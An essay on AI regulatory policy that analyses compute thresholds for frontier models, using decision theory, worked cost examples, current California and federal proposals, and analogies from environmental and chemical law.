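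The invented example shows how valuable the warning could be. The frontier model has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe over 10,000 attempts, or one in 10 million per attempt. If a mid-size model reaches the same level a year later and people make 400,000 attempts with it, the yearly chance rises to about 4% and the expected cost to about $20 billion. Weaker safeguards would raise both further. If defenders use the year to fix vulnerable software or tighten checks on dangerous materials, they can reduce both the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does.

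They may not have a full year. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier in general ability, which is enough time to repair a known software flaw but rarely enough to pass a law. Compute thresholds may also miss the first model with a new capability, since most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Testing frontier models also does not reveal dangers that arise only in smaller models, such as a distilled model that never learned to refuse or a specialized biology model with skills that no chatbot has.

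## When a single cutoff is the right rule, and where to put it

If the share of dangerous models rises steadily with training compute, a single cutoff is the best rule based on compute alone. If the share dips in the middle, regulating separate bands of compute can work better, but only when the harm from missing a dangerous model falls within a fairly narrow range. When that harm is very large, a single low cutoff is best again. That supports lowering the American threshold from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25, as Anthropic and a new California bill propose. But nobody has measured the share of dangerous models at each level of compute, which would settle the question.

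### The Karlin–Rubin theorem

The statisticians Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin proved the underlying result in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio* (1956). Suppose an inspector cannot see whether a machine part is defective but can measure a number x that tends to be higher for defective parts. Let f₁(x) be how common the reading x is among defective parts and f₀(x) how common it is among sound ones. The likelihood ratio is

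L(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

A reading of x multiplies the odds that a part is defective by L(x). If L rises with x, a part with a higher reading is always better to inspect. An inspector who checks a part with a low reading and skips one with a high reading could do better by swapping them. So the best rule is to inspect every part with a reading above some cutoff. For a given rate of false alarms, no other rule based on x catches more defective parts.

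For AI models, x is training compute and a dangerous model is the defective part. The condition concerns the odds that a model is dangerous, so a cutoff can be the best rule even if a few small models are dangerous and many large ones are harmless. The theorem shows that a cutoff is the best way to use compute as a proxy for danger, but not that compute is a good proxy.

Where to put the cutoff depends on costs. Let p(x) be the share of models with compute x that are dangerous, r the cost of reviewing one model and m the cost of missing a dangerous one. If a review always finds the danger and prevents the harm, it is worth doing when

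p(x) > r / m

If p rises steadily, it crosses r / m at most once, and the regulator needs only one cutoff. If p rises, falls and rises again, it may cross three times, and the best rule then covers two separate bands.

### An example with four bands

All the figures in this example are invented.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models | Dangerous models | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^24 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
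| 10^24 to 10^25 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Above 10^26 | 10 | 6 | 60% |

A review counts as a loss of 1 unit and a missed dangerous model as a loss of 15, so reviewing the models in a band is worthwhile if more than 1/15 of them (6.7%) are dangerous.

| Models reviewed | Reviews | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | 10 | 24 | 370 |
| Above 10^25 | 60 | 22 | 390 |
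| Above 10^24 | 260 | 2 | 290 |
| 10^24 to 10^25, and above 10^26 | 210 | 4 | 270 |

Lowering the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25 produces a net loss of 20 units, because the 50 added reviews cost 50 and find only two dangerous models, which saves 30. Lowering it again to 10^24 costs another 200 but saves another 300. A legislature that lowered the cutoff one step at a time and checked the results after each would probably stop too early.

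The two-band rule costs the least of the four, but it is the best compute rule only if a missed dangerous model costs between 10 and 25 times as much as a review. Below 10, the 10^24–10^25 band isn't worth reviewing. Above 25, the 10^25–10^26 band is worth reviewing too, so the rule becomes a single cutoff at 10^24. That cutoff remains the best rule until a miss costs 500 times as much as a review, when it becomes worthwhile to review every model.

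For catastrophes, the ratio could easily exceed 25. Suppose a review costs $1 million and a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the amount at which the American statutes define a catastrophe. The expected cost of a miss is then $50 million, 50 times the cost of a review. The single cutoff at 10^24 costs $360 million, and the two-band rule costs $410 million. A dip in risk therefore matters less for laws about catastrophes than for laws about ordinary harm.

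A two-band rule would also be easy to avoid by training a larger model. A developer planning a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could escape review by increasing it to 1.01 × 10^25. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, the extra compute would cost less than $800,000 and produce a slightly better model. If mid-size models are dangerous because many of them are distilled or specialize in biology, a law should name those features. President Biden's executive order did this for biology, and the first version of New York's law did it for distillation.

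### Adding a cheap screen

A regulator can use a short set of tests to decide which models need a full review. Suppose the set costs 0.1 units per model, flags 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The regulator runs it on all 250 models between 10^24 and 10^26, fully reviews the ones it flags, and still reviews everything above 10^26.

| Source of cost | Calculation | Cost |
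|---|---|---|
| Screening | 250 × 0.1 | 25 |
| Reviews of flagged models | 22 × 0.9 + 228 × 0.05 | 31.2 |
| Dangerous models that pass the screen | 22 × 0.1 × 15 | 33 |
| Reviews above 10^26 | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| Dangerous models below 10^24 | 2 × 15 | 30 |
| Total | | 129.2 |

This is less than half the loss under the best rule based on compute alone. The screen beats the two-band rule as long as it detects more than about 44% of the dangerous models. Real tests could detect a smaller share if developers train their models to pass them.

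Compute is still useful for exempting small models, because extending the screen to the 1,000 smallest would cost at least 100 units and save at most 30. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) likewise recommended combining compute thresholds with capability evaluations in its comments on a California draft report.

### Gaming the cutoff

Worse performance deters developers from making large cuts in compute, but a developer just above the threshold needs only a small cut to get below it. Going from 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to 9.9 × 10^25 cuts compute by 10%. If reducible loss falls with the 0.05 power of compute, this cut raises it by only about 0.5%.

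Companies respond to thresholds in other areas of law. Many French labor rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that France has far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. There seems to be no comparable study of AI developers, whose compute figures are mostly secret.

Gaming can also change which cutoff is best. Suppose that, in the four-band example, the developers of three dangerous models above 10^26 reduce their training compute to just below that level. The 10^26 cutoff now leads to seven reviews and 27 missed models, so its loss rises from 370 to 412. The 10^25 cutoff still catches all three models and its loss stays at 390, so it is now the better choice. To get below 10^25, the developers would have to cut their compute more than tenfold, which would hurt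 performance much more.

If developers keep models just below the cutoff to avoid a review, the theorem's condition that risk rises steadily with compute is also less likely to hold. The developers with the most to gain from avoiding a review may be those who expect it to go badly. If so, models just below the cutoff could be more dangerous than those just above it, even if risk would otherwise rise steadily.

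Developers have less reason to avoid a threshold if crossing it brings only a few new duties. LawAI recommends combining compute thresholds with tiered requirements, multiple definitions and exemptions. For example, a law could require a notice at 10^25 FLOP and an audit at 10^26. Each threshold would then add fewer duties than a single cutoff that imposed both, though developers could still game the higher threshold.

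### Exempting small developers

The usual argument for exempting small firms is that some compliance costs are the same for firms of any size. Suppose a set of safety duties costs any developer $2 million a year and halves the harm from its models. If the models would otherwise do $1 million of harm a year, the duties prevent $500,000 of it, which is less than they cost. The benefit exceeds the cost only if the models would otherwise do more than $4 million of harm a year.

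Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, shows in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2019) that this reasoning is incomplete. Exempt firms may do more harm per unit of output because no rule restrains them, and the exemption attracts business to them. Some larger firms also shrink to qualify for the exemption.

Kaplow finds that a firm's incentive to shrink can be too weak as well as too strong. A firm that shrinks to escape regulation does more harm per unit but produces fewer units, so its total harm may go up or down. The firm ignores this change. Kaplow also finds that higher compliance costs do not always justify a larger exemption.

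The argument works for harms that grow with a company's business, such as fraud. It is weaker for catastrophes, since a company with little revenue could release the weights of a dangerous model for free. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that startups and smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That is probably true on average, but training costs are falling quickly. A revenue exemption is easier to defend as relief for companies that cannot afford to comply than as a judgment that their models are safe.

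### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes federal duties for developers of models that require more than 10^25 training FLOP, if those developers also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The dollar amounts would rise with inflation. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and the framework suggests that a threshold based on capability might make sense later.

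The size test in Anthropic's proposal differs from the one in California's SB 53, which counts all of a company's revenue. A large retailer that trained a model above the compute threshold would count as a large frontier developer under SB 53, but the proposal would exempt it unless its AI business was also large.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In October 2026, after a draft bill by Anthropic leaked, he accepted that parts of it might make sense for companies at the real frontier but argued that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*,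 2026). Smaller firms would then bear costs that well-funded laboratories can absorb more easily.

The framework's second condition addresses much of this. Under it, a startup with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt however large its models were. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the leaked draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

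Sacks has a better point with the word "eventually". The $500 million cutoff for AI revenue is adjusted only for inflation, so as the AI industry grows, many companies could pass it while remaining far behind the frontier. Most would still be exempt if they only used other companies' models. But the framework's short definition leaves unclear whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model must count the original training compute. If it must, the law could reach many more businesses.

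His figure for the frontier is also doubtful, since some models that advanced the frontier were below 10^26, according to McCandlish's disclosure. Even if the gap were 100-fold, that alone would not make 10^25 the wrong threshold. In the four-band example, lowering the cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25 is worthwhile if at least four of the 50 models in between are dangerous. If ten were, the net gain would be 100 units. A high share of dangerous models is more plausible because that band includes frontier models, although capable models are not necessarily dangerous.

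The dispute is partly about motives. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licenses. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replied that licensing does not necessarily lead to regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to their own advantage. A well-chosen threshold could still benefit the company that proposed it, so the company's motive is not enough to judge the threshold by.

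### California's recommendations and AB 1

California is moving toward stricter rules and a lower threshold. A press release from 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists the recommendations of a report that Newsom commissioned. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature on the recommendations from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

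On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would revise SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses the bill, reports in *RTFB* that it would lower the model threshold to 10^25 FLOP. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would bring more companies under the state's rules.

The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes two tiers of requirements. Some apply to every frontier developer, while the strongest apply only to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. These companies would have to accept independent evaluators assigned by the state. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if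 lives were at imminent risk.

| | SB 53 | Anthropic's framework | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Test for a large developer | More than $500 million in total revenue | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | More than $100 million a year on frontier research and development |
| Smaller developers above the compute threshold | Lighter duties | Exempt | Lighter duties |

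Sacks's objection applies better to AB 1 than to Anthropic's framework. Many startups can afford a 10^25 FLOP training run, so a company could become a frontier developer and take on some duties long before it was large. This is a bigger problem if those duties are expensive. Filing an incident report is cheap, but assessing a model for catastrophic risk may not be.

The spending test improves on a revenue test by covering a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. It also restores the $100 million figure that an earlier version of SB 53 used as its revenue threshold. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators raised that threshold to $500 million to address opposition to the bill.

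A second bill, SB 27 by Senator Josh Becker, would regulate companies' research more directly. Mowshowitz describes a cap on the share of compute that a frontier company can devote to AI research and development. The cap would address Kaplan's objection to limits on single training runs because it would apply to all of the company's research.

### Ways to revise the number

Any fixed threshold will become outdated, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Algorithms improve each year, so a given capability takes less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But the number of large models is also growing, and unless the threshold rises, a rule meant for a few exceptional models will cover hundreds. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raises both concerns, but no single change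 to a compute threshold can address both.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the law is for. If the law is meant to catch every model that can, for example, guide someone through making a virus, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to gain that ability. If the law is meant to give early warning of new abilities, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train frontier models. A law might need both kinds of threshold, with testing for the newest models and basic safeguards for any model above a fixed level of ability.

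California legislators have considered letting officials change the compute threshold without a new law. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new thresholds by regulation, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. If the agency had not acted by January 2027, the original thresholds would have stayed in force. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California Assembly analysis, but legislators later removed that power.

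The final law requires only a yearly review. Under its published criteria, the California Department of Technology must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and align its recommendation with any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes. The department accepted public comments until June 2026. AB 1 came less than four weeks before the department's first report was due, so legislators were considering a new number before the formal process had produced one.

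The EU's process is quicker in principle. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for changing it. The Commission had not changed the threshold by October 2026.

LawAI recommends that legislators state the law's purpose, schedule periodic reviews, and have a body with the necessary information and expertise update the threshold. That body needs the stated purpose to know whether the threshold should follow a fixed level of capability or the moving frontier.

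Anthropic's leaked draft bill shows the risk of leaving updates to Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft "remarkably rigid". The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and the bill would override the state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Cimino has since said that Anthropic will revise the language on state laws.

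Legislators could also write a schedule into the law that lowers the compute threshold automatically, much as SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year. But there is no official index of training efficiency as there is of prices, and a schedule based on a bad forecast could soon set the threshold far too high or too low.

A draft of SB 1047 took a more direct approach. According to the commentary *Thoughts on SB 1047*, it also covered models below 10^26 FLOP if developers expected them to match what models above that amount could do in 2024. This would have accounted for better algorithms without updating the threshold. However, hardly anyone had trained a model that large by 2024, so developers would have had little to compare their models with.

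### Relative thresholds and model counts

A relative threshold moves automatically with the frontier. It might cover the ten largest models, or every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models different thresholds would cover. The Center for Data Innovation reports separate projections by Epoch AI for the 10^26 threshold.

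| Threshold | Forecast number of models |
|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 103–306 in total by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 45–148 in total by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning); about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 (Epoch AI) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14–16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |
| Ten largest models | Always ten |

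At 14–16 models a year, the relative threshold would cover about 60 over the four years, which is within the forecast range for the fixed threshold of 10^26. Its advantage is that the yearly number stays about the same, so a regulator can plan its staffing. By contrast, Epoch AI's projection for 10^26 implies that the total almost doubles each year between 2027 and 2030.

These forecasts may be too high. CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 in May 2026, and reaching 30 in 2027 would take a tenfold increase in less than two years. But the CSIS count may miss models whose developers publish nothing.

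The burden on the industry depends more on the number of companies covered than on the number of models. If the ratio in Epoch AI's June 2025 count held (33 models to 12 developers), the forecast 103–306 models would come from about 40 to 110 developers worldwide. That is many more than the few companies at the frontier, but far from most of Silicon Valley. A size test like Anthropic's would exempt some of these developers.

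Under a relative threshold, such as one that covers the ten largest models, a developer can't tell before training whether its model will be covered, because that depends on what its rivals are doing in secret. This conflicts with the aims California's department must consider in its review, which favor definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can check.

One very large training run can also exempt every other model. If the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a rule covering models within a factor of ten would begin at 5 × 10^25. If one company then trained a model on 6 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 6 × 10^26, and the law would no longer cover the previous largest model, even though that model had become no safer.

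The EU avoids part of this problem by defining high-impact capabilities in relation to the most advanced models and only presuming that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have them. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to go further and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition would track the danger more closely than any compute threshold, but developers wouldn't know whether the law applied until they had a trained model to test.

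## Size thresholds in environmental and chemical law

Environmental and chemical laws have used size thresholds for decades, and some of those thresholds failed in ways that critics now predict for compute. Small polluters together emitted about as much as large ones, and no single quantity could suit both gasoline and dioxin. Legislators and agencies usually kept the threshold and added other rules, such as a list of substances covered in any quantity. AI laws could borrow some of these additions, such as separate rules for specialized models and a clear power to change the threshold. Additions that rely on measuring toxicity or counting physical goods are harder to borrow, because there is no agreed scale for how dangerous a model is, and because anyone can copy software.

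### Many small polluters

Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act (as published on govinfo) covers hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and mercury compounds. A "major source" is a site that emits, or could emit even with its pollution controls, at least 10 tons a year of one of these pollutants or 25 tons of several combined. Smaller stationary sources are "area sources", which include gas stations, print shops, dry cleaners and home wood stoves.

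A rule for major sources alone would miss a lot of pollution. The Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's guide *Toxic Pollutant Source Categories* cites an older estimate by the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that major sources account for 24% of man-made air toxics and area sources, which fall below the threshold, for 26%. Area sources therefore emitted just over half of the two groups' combined total, which excludes vehicles. These shares are only a rough guide to harm, since some pollutants are much more toxic than others and a dry cleaner may be directly below an apartment.

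When Congress rewrote the section in 1990, it provided for regulating small sources, such as dry cleaners, without lowering the threshold to include them. It told EPA to identify the 30 pollutants from area sources that most threatened health in the largest number of cities. EPA then had to regulate enough kinds of area source to cover 90% of area-source emissions of those pollutants. EPA's *Area Sources of Urban Air Toxics* lists the 68 kinds it chose, and EHS Daily Advisor's *Major Findings from the Second Integrated Urban Air Report to Congress* reports that all 68 now have emission standards. These standards can be less strict than those for major sources. An existing major source generally has to limit emissions at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12% of similar sites, while EPA can let area sources use generally available technology.

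An AI law could set a target of this kind by requiring a regulator to cover the models that account for 90% of use. For hosted models, a short list might be enough, since ten model versions bring in 88% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in the median week. But revenue is a poor guide to harm. EPA could estimate emissions because dry cleaners are much alike and buy measurable amounts of solvent, whereas nobody knows what share of harmful AI use involves any particular kind of model.

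Inspectors also cannot visit downloaded copies of a model when nobody knows where they are. EPA solved a similar problem with wood stoves by requiring manufacturers to meet standards before selling new stoves. The equivalent for open-weight models is a duty on the developer before release. This would be less effective because users can remove a model's safeguards fairly easily, while few people rebuild their stoves.

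Avoiding the threshold also reduces harm more reliably in pollution law than in AI regulation. A major source can potentially become an area source by installing pollution-reducing equipment, according to *Major and minor sources*, a guide from the compliance company J. J. Keller. A plant that goes from 11 tons to 9 to escape the stricter rules emits two tons less. A developer that trims a training run to just below 10^26 FLOP and makes up the difference with better data has an equally capable model and fewer duties. Tons of a pollutant are much more directly tied to harm than operations in a training run are, so a plant can't easily cut its tonnage without also cutting the harm.

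### A number that an agency could not change

The Clean Air Act also requires permits to build and operate large plants, and the statute itself sets the thresholds. A new plant needs a construction permit if it could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain types of plant, and an operating permit if it could emit 100 tons. These numbers suited pollutants such as sulfur dioxide. After EPA decided to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, it concluded that the permit rules applied to those gases too. Carbon dioxide is emitted in far larger amounts than sulfur dioxide, so the same thresholds would have covered hotels, office buildings and large shops.

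EPA's projections, which appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2014), were dramatic.

| | Without greenhouse gases | With greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly administrative cost of construction permits | $12 million | More than $1.5 billion |
| Sites that need an operating permit | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
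| Yearly administrative cost of operating permits | $62 million | $21 billion |

In 2010 EPA tried to exempt small sites through the Tailoring Rule, which raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons a year. The Supreme Court struck down the new threshold, holding that an agency "may not rewrite clear statutory terms" just because they work badly in practice. It also held that EPA had created the problem by misreading the law, since "any air pollutant" did not have to include a gas for which the thresholds made no sense. Nor could EPA just promise to leave small sites alone, because the Clean Air Act allows private citizens to sue those sites.

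Justice Stephen Breyer and three colleagues disagreed with this part of the decision. The majority had read an unwritten exception into the words "any air pollutant", and Breyer thought EPA could just as well read one into the numerical threshold. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that, unlike the words, the number was not open to interpretation.

The Supreme Court still let EPA impose greenhouse-gas controls on plants that already needed a construction permit because of their other pollution. When Justice Scalia announced the decision, he said that EPA had wanted to cover the sources of 86% of greenhouse gases from stationary sites and could still cover the sources of 83%. Large plants tend to emit a lot of both greenhouse gases and other pollutants, so the existing thresholds for other pollutants covered nearly all of the important sites.

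An AI law could use existing coverage in the same way. If a company already has duties because of one very large model, the law could extend some of them to its smaller and distilled models without covering new companies. This would cover a model that a frontier developer distills from one of its own, but not a newcomer's cheap model. Newcomers may matter more in AI than the missing 3% did for greenhouse gases.

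The ruling also shows that a number written into a statute can be hard for a regulator to change. California's technology department can only recommend a change to the threshold in SB 53, so it could not attempt a Tailoring Rule. New York courts would apply state law to a rule by the state's regulator, but a rule that replaced the statutory figure would invite the same objection. Federal agencies have had even less room to reinterpret statutes since 2024, when the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress enacts a compute threshold, it will need to say explicitly who can change it.

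In a 1986 law, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories and some other sites to report the toxic chemicals they release. The ordinary thresholds are 25,000 pounds a year for a chemical that a site makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in other ways. EPA's *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals* (1999) explains that the agency may set a different threshold if the reports still cover "a substantial majority of total releases" from the sites subject to the law. This condition prevents the agency from raising the threshold so high that hardly any site has to report.

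A compute law could set a similar condition, such as requiring any new threshold to still cover most models above a stated level of capability. Even so, regulators may go years without using their power to change a threshold. EPA did not lower the threshold for any chemical until 1999, 13 years after the law passed, and the European Commission has not yet used its power to change the 10^25 threshold.

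### Small amounts of very dangerous substances

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, requires more safety data as a company makes or imports more of a substance. The European Chemicals Agency's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) sets out the first two steps. A company must register a substance at one tonne a year and carry out a chemical safety assessment at 10 tonnes. Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the HSA, lists further requirements at 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Its counterpart in Northern Ireland, HSENI, notes that the requirements are cumulative, so a company at 100 tonnes must also supply everything required at 10.

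Tonnage is a rough measure of how many people might come into contact with a substance, not of how toxic it is, so REACH set separate rules for dangerous chemicals. During the phase-in, companies had until 2018 to register most existing substances they made in quantities of 1 to 100 tonnes. For substances that cause cancer, genetic damage or reproductive harm, the deadline was 2010 if they made one tonne or more, the same deadline as for ordinary substances above 1,000 tonnes.

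The stronger correction has no quantity threshold. European authorities can put a substance on an authorization list if, for example, it causes cancer or builds up in the body and persists in the environment. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, gives the full criteria. Nobody may then use a listed substance without permission for that specific use. *Authorisation for the use of substances of concern*, on the Luxembourg government's portal Guichet.lu, notes that this applies even below one tonne, where the substance may never have been registered.

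But the authorities have to find out that a substance is dangerous before they can list it. According to HSA's summary, for existing substances that are made in small amounts and show no warning signs, REACH requires data only on physical and chemical properties, such as flammability, and not on toxicity. REACH therefore has a milder version of the gap in compute thresholds, since its rule on who must produce safety data exempts some of the products nobody has examined. REACH also counts tonnage separately for each company, so twenty companies that each make 0.9 tonnes can put 18 tonnes of a substance on the market without registering it.

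The most extreme correction for potency is in the Toxics Release Inventory. In 1999 EPA set the reporting threshold for dioxins, a group of highly toxic compounds that form as by-products of burning and some chemical processes, at 0.1 gram a year. That is roughly 113 million times lower than the usual threshold of 25,000 pounds (about 11.3 million grams). EPA also lowered the thresholds for several other chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things, though by much less.

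EPA counted a chemical as persistent if its half-life was at least two months in water, soil or sediment, or two days in air. International agreements that ban or severely restrict chemicals often use six months for water, soil and sediment. EPA chose the lower threshold because the inventory only requires companies to disclose information. Heim and Koessler apply the same principle to compute, arguing that cruder triggers should lead to lighter duties.

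Whether the law covers a chemical can also depend on its physical form. EPA's *EPCRA Section 313 Chemical List for Reporting Year 2024* (2025) includes zinc only as fume or dust and sulfuric acid only as an aerosol, because people can inhale those forms. Similarly, a company can keep a model's parameters on its own server behind filters or release them for anyone to download, so a law could reasonably set a lower compute threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

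President Biden's executive order corrected for potency by setting a separate threshold for biological models, at a thousandth of the general one. No one knows whether a thousandth was right. Toxicologists can compare chemicals by the dose that harms an animal, and a gram of dioxin is equally toxic in any factory. But a model's hazard depends on its tools, its safeguards and how well its potential victims have prepared, and benchmark scores cannot be converted into expected harm.

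A rule that covered listed kinds of dangerous model at any size would not need a conversion factor, but regulators would still need a way to find the models. The Toxics Release Inventory applies its 0.1-gram threshold for dioxins only to sites in certain industries with at least ten full-time employees, and EPA can identify those sites. An AI rule with no compute threshold could apply to every student who fine-tunes a small biology model.

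### Measuring the wrong thing

Regulators can also measure a quantity accurately and still miss most of the harm. EPA's first air quality standard for dust, in 1971, was based on the total weight of particles suspended in the air. The nose and throat trap most large particles, while smaller ones reach deep into the lungs. But large particles dominate the total weight, because the weight of a sphere increases with the cube of its diameter. One particle that is 10 micrometers across weighs as much as

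(10 / 2.5)^3 = 64

particles that are 2.5 micrometers across, or a million that are 0.1 micrometers across. A city could meet a limit on total dust by controlling coarse dust from roads and building sites while the most harmful part of its air pollution hardly changed.

EPA replaced its original particle standard in 1987 with one for PM10, particles up to about 10 micrometers across, and added one for PM2.5 in 1997. Even PM2.5, which is measured by mass, barely reflects ultrafine particles, because they are smaller than 0.1 micrometers and weigh almost nothing. Researchers usually count them instead. The United States has no air quality standard for ultrafine particles. The EU's 2024 air quality directive requires governments to monitor them but does not set a limit.

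A FLOP count has a similar weakness with reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of capability for little compute. The nearest equivalent of moving to PM2.5 would be to give those operations more weight. By an ordinary count, a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and a tenth as much reinforcement learning is well below the American threshold. If each operation of reinforcement learning counted 20 times, the total would be

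5 × 10^25 + 20 × (5 × 10^24) = 1.5 × 10^26

and the model would be above it.

The weight of 20 is hard to justify. Researchers who studied particles could compare death rates in cities with different levels of pollution, and the chemistry of the lungs did not change during their research. Nobody has comparable data on reinforcement learning and harm, and a weight that suited the methods of 2025 could be wrong by 2027.

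American law presumes that polymers, which consist of long chains of repeating units, are safer when their molecules are larger, because very large molecules do not easily pass through skin or cell membranes. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must normally notify EPA before it makes a new chemical, but many polymers are exempt. A polymer can qualify if its average molecular weight is at least 1,000, with less than 10% of the material below 500 and less than 25% below 1,000. The limits on lighter molecules matter because a polymer with a high average weight can still contain many small molecules that the body absorbs. The EU's REACH regulation also exempts polymers from registration, according to ECHA.

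EPA later found cases where the presumption was unsafe. The exemption excludes water-absorbing polymers with an average molecular weight of 10,000 or more, because of evidence that their particles can damage the lungs. Since 2010 it has also excluded certain fluorinated polymers that may break down into smaller, long-lasting chemicals. Similarly, a large AI model could be safe as released but lead to harm if other developers distilled it into small models without safeguards.

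The polymer exemption presumes that large molecules are safer because a physical barrier stops them. Nothing similar stops a large AI model from doing harm, so there is no good case for an AI law that presumes large models are safer. The exemption is still a useful example because EPA stated its presumption openly, set conditions for it, and removed groups of polymers when the evidence contradicted it.

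### Adding up quantities below the limit

A site can hold several dangerous substances, each just below its own limit. The EU's Seveso III Directive deals with this by adding fractions. It is named after an Italian town near a chemical plant that released dioxin in 1976, and it aims to prevent major industrial accidents. A site is covered if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

where each q is the amount of a substance on the site and each Q is the limit for that substance. There are two tiers of limits, with stricter duties above the higher one. Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia.

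| Substance | Amount (tonnes) | Lower limit (tonnes) | Fraction of lower limit | Upper limit (tonnes) | Fraction of upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 25 | 0.24 |
| Ammonia | 25 | 50 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.125 |
| Total | | | 1.1 | | 0.365 |

The site is covered at the lower tier even though neither gas reaches its own limit. Its operator needs a policy for preventing major accidents but does not have to write the full safety report required at the upper tier.

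Chlorine and ammonia belong in the same sum because both are toxic to breathe. The directive requires separate sums for health hazards, for fire and explosion, and for harm to aquatic life, and it covers a site if any sum reaches 1. Operators count the largest amount of each substance likely to be present at one time. They can ignore a substance at or below 2% of its limit if it is stored where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

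It makes sense to add the fractions because the limits already account for each substance's potency. The lower limit is 0.15 tonnes for methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, and 2,500 tonnes for gasoline. Ammonium nitrate has four lower limits, from 10 tonnes for rejected material to 5,000 tonnes for some fertilizers. Dioxins have a limit of one kilogram, but the quantity of each kind is weighted by its toxicity. The least toxic kind on the directive's list has a weighting factor of 0.0003, so about 3.3 tonnes of it count the same as one kilogram of the most toxic.

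A compute law could add up a company's training runs in the same way. Four models that each took 4 × 10^25 FLOP would total 1.6 times the American threshold, so the law would cover the company even though no single model reached the threshold. This would address Kaplan's objection to limits on single training runs. It would be better for deciding which companies to watch than for judging their models, because two models that are each too weak to plan a cyberattack are probably still too weak together, whereas two leaking tanks release twice as much gas as one.

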